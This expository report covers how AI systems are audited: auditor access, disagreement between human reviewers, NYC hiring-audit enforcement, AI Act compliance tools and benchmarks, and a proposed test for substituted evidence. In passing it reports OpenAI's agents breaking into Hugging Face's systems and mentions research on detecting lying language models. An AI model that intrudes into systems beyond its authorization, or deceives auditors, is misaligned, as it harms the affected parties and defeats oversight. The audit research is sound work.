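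How much an auditor can see depends on who holds the records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of access. Access to the model ranges from sending it questions to inspecting its internal workings, while "outside-the-box" access covers documents, logs, code and training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes an intermediate position, in which an investigator has the logs, the model's standing instructions, the document store it searches and the records of its actions, but not its internals. The benefits agency is in this position because it bought the model. An auditor should ask for all four. The document store, for instance, would show whether the assistant still relies on last year's rules on work abroad.

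More access to a model doesn't always help an auditor much. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained software to carry out three audit tasks. They varied the software's size, how many queries it could send and how much of the audited models' internals it could see. For measuring a gap between two groups, more queries and a larger auditing program helped more than seeing the model's internals. For detecting lies by language models, access to the first internal layer was crucial, and further layers added little.

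In one task that closely resembles a substitution, the developer sometimes gave the auditor the model's response to a different input from the one she had sent. Access to the model's internals was decisive here. The audited models in this task were 1,500 small classifiers that Goyal and colleagues had trained for the experiment, so the result may not carry over to large commercial systems. Still, it suggests that an auditor who suspects deliberate deception needs deeper access than one who suspects an honest mistake.

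The benefits agency's oversight entry depends on what caseworkers do, so seeing inside the model would do little to settle it. The auditor needs the caseworkers' time and the agency's permission, and an outsider may get neither. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that third parties' access to the most advanced systems is at the developer's discretion. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and they had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. Under terms like these, an auditor who finds halfway through that the evidence concerns the wrong property may have no right to ask for other evidence.

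Internal auditors see more than outsiders do, and they do much of the auditing. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems with several connected components, found that nearly 75% took an internal approach. It rejects trade secrecy as an excuse for excluding outsiders, and cites a shared audit programme for medical devices that gives regulators full access.

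Outsiders have some advantages too. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that researchers and users often see real-world behaviour that controlled tests miss. An auditor with no help from the benefits agency could ask applicants for the letters they received by email and use public tools to check the files for signed metadata. She could also look at how often people win appeals against the agency's decisions, though a high rate wouldn't show whether the assistant or the caseworker was at fault. She has no comparable way to find out from outside whether caseworkers catch wrong answers. If the agency won't allow a test, she should leave that part of the finding open and name the test she could not run.

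## How reliable human reviewers and AI compliance tools are

Real reviewers miss some mismatches, unlike the auditor in the invented audit of the benefits agency, who notices every one. Two careful people can also report quite different faults in the same document.

### Two readers of the same safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning in three real safety cases. One supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. Another was a preliminary argument for the safety of European airspace as a whole, and the third concerned a store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay. Two members of the team read each case separately, noted every step they considered faulty, and then agreed on a joint list.

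| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Joint list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Waste store | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

Only eight of the 45 faults were found by both reviewers. This is partly because one faulty inference appears 15 times in the vertical separation case, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few. Counting that inference once leaves 31 faults, but still only five or six were found by both reviewers. Reviewer A also flagged a step in the waste case that the two later agreed was sound.

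About two-thirds of the faults in the vertical separation case concerned relevance, and one of them comes close to substituting one property for another. The safety case includes the claim that there is enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training is valid. Three of the four reasons given are only that somebody has specified various parts of the training, and a completely specified training programme can still teach the wrong things.

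Both reviewers noticed the change of object in the whole-airspace case, which treats the entire airspace as safe because each region is safe. The case leaves out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a neighbouring region. The reviewers agreed much less about unclear language in the vertical separation case, where each marked two passages and none were the same.

These numbers don't give a rate of missed faults, because nobody knows how many both reviewers overlooked. The reviewers also expected to find fallacies and were not experts in aviation or waste storage, so an engineer might defend some of the steps they rejected. They judged only the reasoning and did not conclude that any of the systems was unsafe. Still, an organisation that relied on either reviewer alone would have missed about 40% of the joint list.

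A second reader helps, but costs money. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) still described reviewing safety arguments as manual work that requires expensive expertise.

### New York's second look at 32 companies

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the city's law on bias audits of hiring software, reviewed the audits that 32 companies had published and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller then examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller published the results in December 2025. The potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of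 results, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

If all 17 were real, the department caught at most one in 17. But the Comptroller called them potential violations, and the city declined to investigate them all fully, so how many were real is unknown. It is also unclear from the accounts whether any involved evidence of the wrong property.

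The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it acted mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to strengthen its reviews of bias audits, consult the city's technology office, and use more interviews and software demonstrations. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them, though it said it might look into some of the potential violations.

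The lack of complaints is weak support for the city's view. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

DLA Piper reports that the department used neither its formal workbook for such reviews nor the help available from the technology office. Its result is therefore better evidence of how hurried reviewers perform than of what careful reviewers can do. But it does show that an official check can make a file look sounder than it is, since a company on the list could have said truthfully that the city had reviewed its audit and raised no objection.

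### What the compliance checkers look at

Software could provide a cheap second review. In a study of 12 public compliance checkers published in September 2026, Tao and colleagues recorded which articles of the AI Act each tool covers and what it requires of its users. They counted an article as covered even if the tool deals with it only superficially.

| Type of tool | Number | Take documents | Cover human oversight (Article 14) | Cover transparency (Article 50) |
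|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching questionnaire | 6 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Fixed questionnaire | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Conversational assistant | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Technical analysis tool | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

Ten of the 12 tools cover the rules on which systems count as high-risk, while only four or five cover each of the detailed requirements for those systems. This makes sense because a few questions can establish what a system is for, but not whether caseworkers catch its mistakes. Many of the tools are offered only for classifying systems. One of the branching questionnaires, which can't be used to check human oversight, had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

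Nine of the tools rely entirely on what users report, so they would never examine the benefits agency's permission export. One of the fixed questionnaires returns a compliance score, and a team could get a good score without testing anything.

Tools that check documents have a better chance of catching a substitution, but they may still miss it. AI Compliance Verifier, an academic tool, turns the Act into checklists, compares them with a model's documentation and reports missing items. It might well flag an empty section on human oversight. It is unclear whether it would flag a section that describes only read-only access, because Tao and colleagues did not test this. COMPL-AI, another academic tool, scores a model's benchmark results. The scores may be useful evidence of resistance to cyberattacks, but they don't measure what a caseworker does with a wrong answer.

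Conversational tools can also change their answers when a user objects. One classified a system as prohibited, then switched to high-risk after the user pushed back. The new answer was correct, but a team could also object to a correct finding, and the tool might change that too.

A tool can also help a team by explaining what the law requires. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) put 110 questions about the Act to five purpose-built assistants and three general systems. Only two of the five consistently beat the general systems. The best assistant overall met about 95% of the criteria for a correct answer, and met all of them on 89% of the questions. In a harder version of the test, a simulated user suggested that each answer might contain errors. Most systems held up well, and some weak ones improved.

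Assistants often named the right article but left out the paragraph, or cited a neighbouring article. That matters for a duty like marking, where Article 50(1) and Article 50(2) require different things. The answer key may also contain a wrong paragraph. For a question about systems that interact directly with people, it lists both Article 50(1) and Article 50(4), which concerns deepfakes and published texts. Virgolin and colleagues work mostly for a regulatory consultancy. Their test covers questions about the law, not the review of compliance files.

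### How model ratings compare with lawyers' ratings

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a task closer to an auditor's work. Real compliance files are rarely public, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 extracts of technical documentation. The model first generated fictional AI systems for eight high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. For each system, it then generated subtle ways to breach one of five articles, including Article 14. Finally, it wrote the extracts, a third of which the researchers steered towards compliance.

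Six people with legal training rated the extracts, and three of them read each one. They scored the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They also found the documents fairly realistic, with a median plausibility score of 4 out of 5.

The experts' agreement was moderate, with a *Krippendorff's alpha* of 0.65. This statistic is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Two experts had strong leanings in opposite directions, and without them alpha would have been 0.79. On one credit-scoring document, one expert gave a 1 and the other two gave a 5.

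Ten language models then rated the same 120 extracts, and the researchers compared each model's score with the median of the three expert scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the median exactly on 60% of the extracts and was more than one point away on only seven. OpenAI's o3-mini was too generous on 54% and too strict on 2%. All ten models are now old, so current ones may well do better.

Telling GPT-4o to be harsh made its scores less generous on average, but they matched the experts' scores less well. Its ratings also got worse when it wasn't given the text of the relevant article, which supports the advice that a reviewer should go back to the legal text.

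For Article 14, the experts' notes repeatedly mention missing controls, such as stop buttons, and a lack of clear information about risks. The documents often left safety to the user and justified this by the wish for a simpler product. (Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote this summary from the experts' notes.)

The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can spot a substituted property. Marino and colleagues told GPT-4.1 mini to invent faults in the systems, not errors in the documentation such as lies or missing details. They also told it not to assert that a system complies. An extract might therefore describe an assistant without a stop button, but it wouldn't normally argue that the assistant meets Article 14 because it is read-only. Some extracts may contain substitutions by accident, but nobody labelled them, so the benchmark can't show how many the models caught.

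### High marks with almost no measured agreement

TERE4AI does a different job from these tools. It reads a system's public documentation, works out the risk class and restates the Act as requirements for that system, each with a reference to the legal text. A team that restates a duty badly can leave out the required property before collecting any evidence, so a good tool for this step would be valuable.

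*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, November 2026) tested the tool on two open-source systems, one for ranking CVs and one for analysing medical scans. The tool produced 250 requirements. Five experts in AI ethics, none of them lawyers, rated a sample of 37 for correctness and completeness on a scale from 1 to 5. Each of the 37 got a 4 or 5 from most of the experts on each measure. Yet the experts agreed with each other slightly less than would be expected by chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.13 for correctness and −0.12 for completeness.

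Both results can be true because of how the statistic works:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Only nine of the 184 correctness scores were below 4. Pairs of experts who rated the same requirement were on the same side of that cutoff 91% of the time, but two scores drawn at random from the whole set would also be on the same side about 91% of the time. The experts therefore agreed no more often than they would have by chance.

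Alpha falls below zero when some experts are consistently more generous than others. Suppose two experts rate ten requirements, and one gives every requirement a 5 while the other gives every one a 4. Both rate all ten highly, but their scores differ 100% of the time. Two scores drawn at random from the 20 would differ only about 53% of the time, so alpha is 1 − (1 / 0.53), or about −0.9. Similarly, one expert here gave every requirement a 5 for correctness, while two others mostly gave 4s.

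The extracts in AIReg-Bench ranged from very poor to very good, so the experts could agree on which were better. In the TERE4AI study, the requirements may all have been good, or the experts may have been too generous to notice the weak ones. We can't tell which from the ratings, because the study didn't deliberately include a requirement known to be wrong.

A language model that rated the same sample agreed with the majority of experts on whether each of the 37 requirements was high or low in correctness and completeness. The majority rated every requirement high on both, so a program that always answered "high" would have done equally well. The same model also checks the tool's output before a user sees it, and had rejected three groups of requirements during that check. A majority of experts rated each of the nine sampled requirements from those groups highly.

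One expert gave two requirements a 2 for correctness, objecting that the tool had turned an option in the Act into an obligation. Another expert gave the same two requirements a 5 each.

The experts also judged whether each requirement supports the ethical principles that the tool had linked to it. One such link was between the duty to keep technical documentation and human oversight. One expert objected that "creating a technical dossier alone does not operationally enable or assign human oversight". The same reasoning would expose the problem with the agency's oversight entry, but most of the experts accepted the link. An organisation that settles such questions by majority vote may overrule the one reviewer who has noticed the problem.

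### A test of whether reviewers notice a substitution

None of these studies inserts a substituted property into a compliance entry and measures how often reviewers or tools detect it. Such a test would need pairs of entries that differ only in whether the evidence fits the requirement.

Suppose the requirement is that a supervisor can quickly withdraw the assistant from use. In the sound entry, the team attaches the record of a drill in which a supervisor removed it from every screen in 12 minutes. In the other, they attach a screenshot of the button that is supposed to do this. Both entries are accurate, equally long and equally confident in tone. Each reviewer should see only one, because comparing them would reveal the answer.

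Half of the entries a reviewer sees should contain a substitution, and the reviewer shouldn't know the proportion. The substitutions should range from easy ones, such as offering citations when the requirement is marking, to hard ones, such as offering a good test of last year's version as evidence about the current one. Some of the sound entries should use valid indirect evidence, such as read-only access as proof that the assistant can't delete records. Otherwise a reviewer who distrusted all indirect evidence would get a perfect score.

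Before the test, a panel would have to agree on the right answer for each entry and write a counterexample for each substitution. If the panel can't agree on an entry, the researchers should drop it, or they will be measuring differences of legal opinion.

The researchers would then count hits (substitutions the reviewer flags) and false alarms (sound entries the reviewer flags). They should also ask the reviewer what each flagged entry is missing, since a suspicious reviewer may flag the right entry for the wrong reason. The table shows invented results for 50 substitutions and 50 sound entries.

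| Reviewer | Hits | False alarms | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50% |
| Flags everything | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% |
| Reads carefully | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 85% |

Substitutions may be much rarer in real files. If 100 of 1,000 entries contained a substitution, a reviewer who accepted everything would be right 90% of the time but catch none of them. The careful reviewer would catch 80 of the 100 but also flag 90 sound entries, so slightly more than half of the flags would be wrong. An organisation would need to know both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate to decide whether the extra checking was worthwhile.

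To measure a hit rate of about 80% to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence, researchers would need about 62 substitutions and a similar number of sound entries. Marino and colleagues expected their experts to spend 20 minutes on each extract. At that pace, one person would need about 41 hours to review them all, so several reviewers would probably have to share the work.

A language model could read the whole set quickly. Researchers could adapt the AIReg-Bench method to write the entries if they allowed faults in the documentation. The test wouldn't work on most of the public compliance checkers, because they don't accept documents.

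The same test could show whether a review method helps. Greenwell and colleagues planned trials in which students and engineers would look for faulty safety arguments, some using a list of 33 common fallacies and some without it. For compliance files, researchers could randomly assign half the reviewers to compare the claim with the legal text field by field before giving a verdict. If those reviewers caught more substitutions without raising many more false alarms, auditors would have good evidence for using the method.
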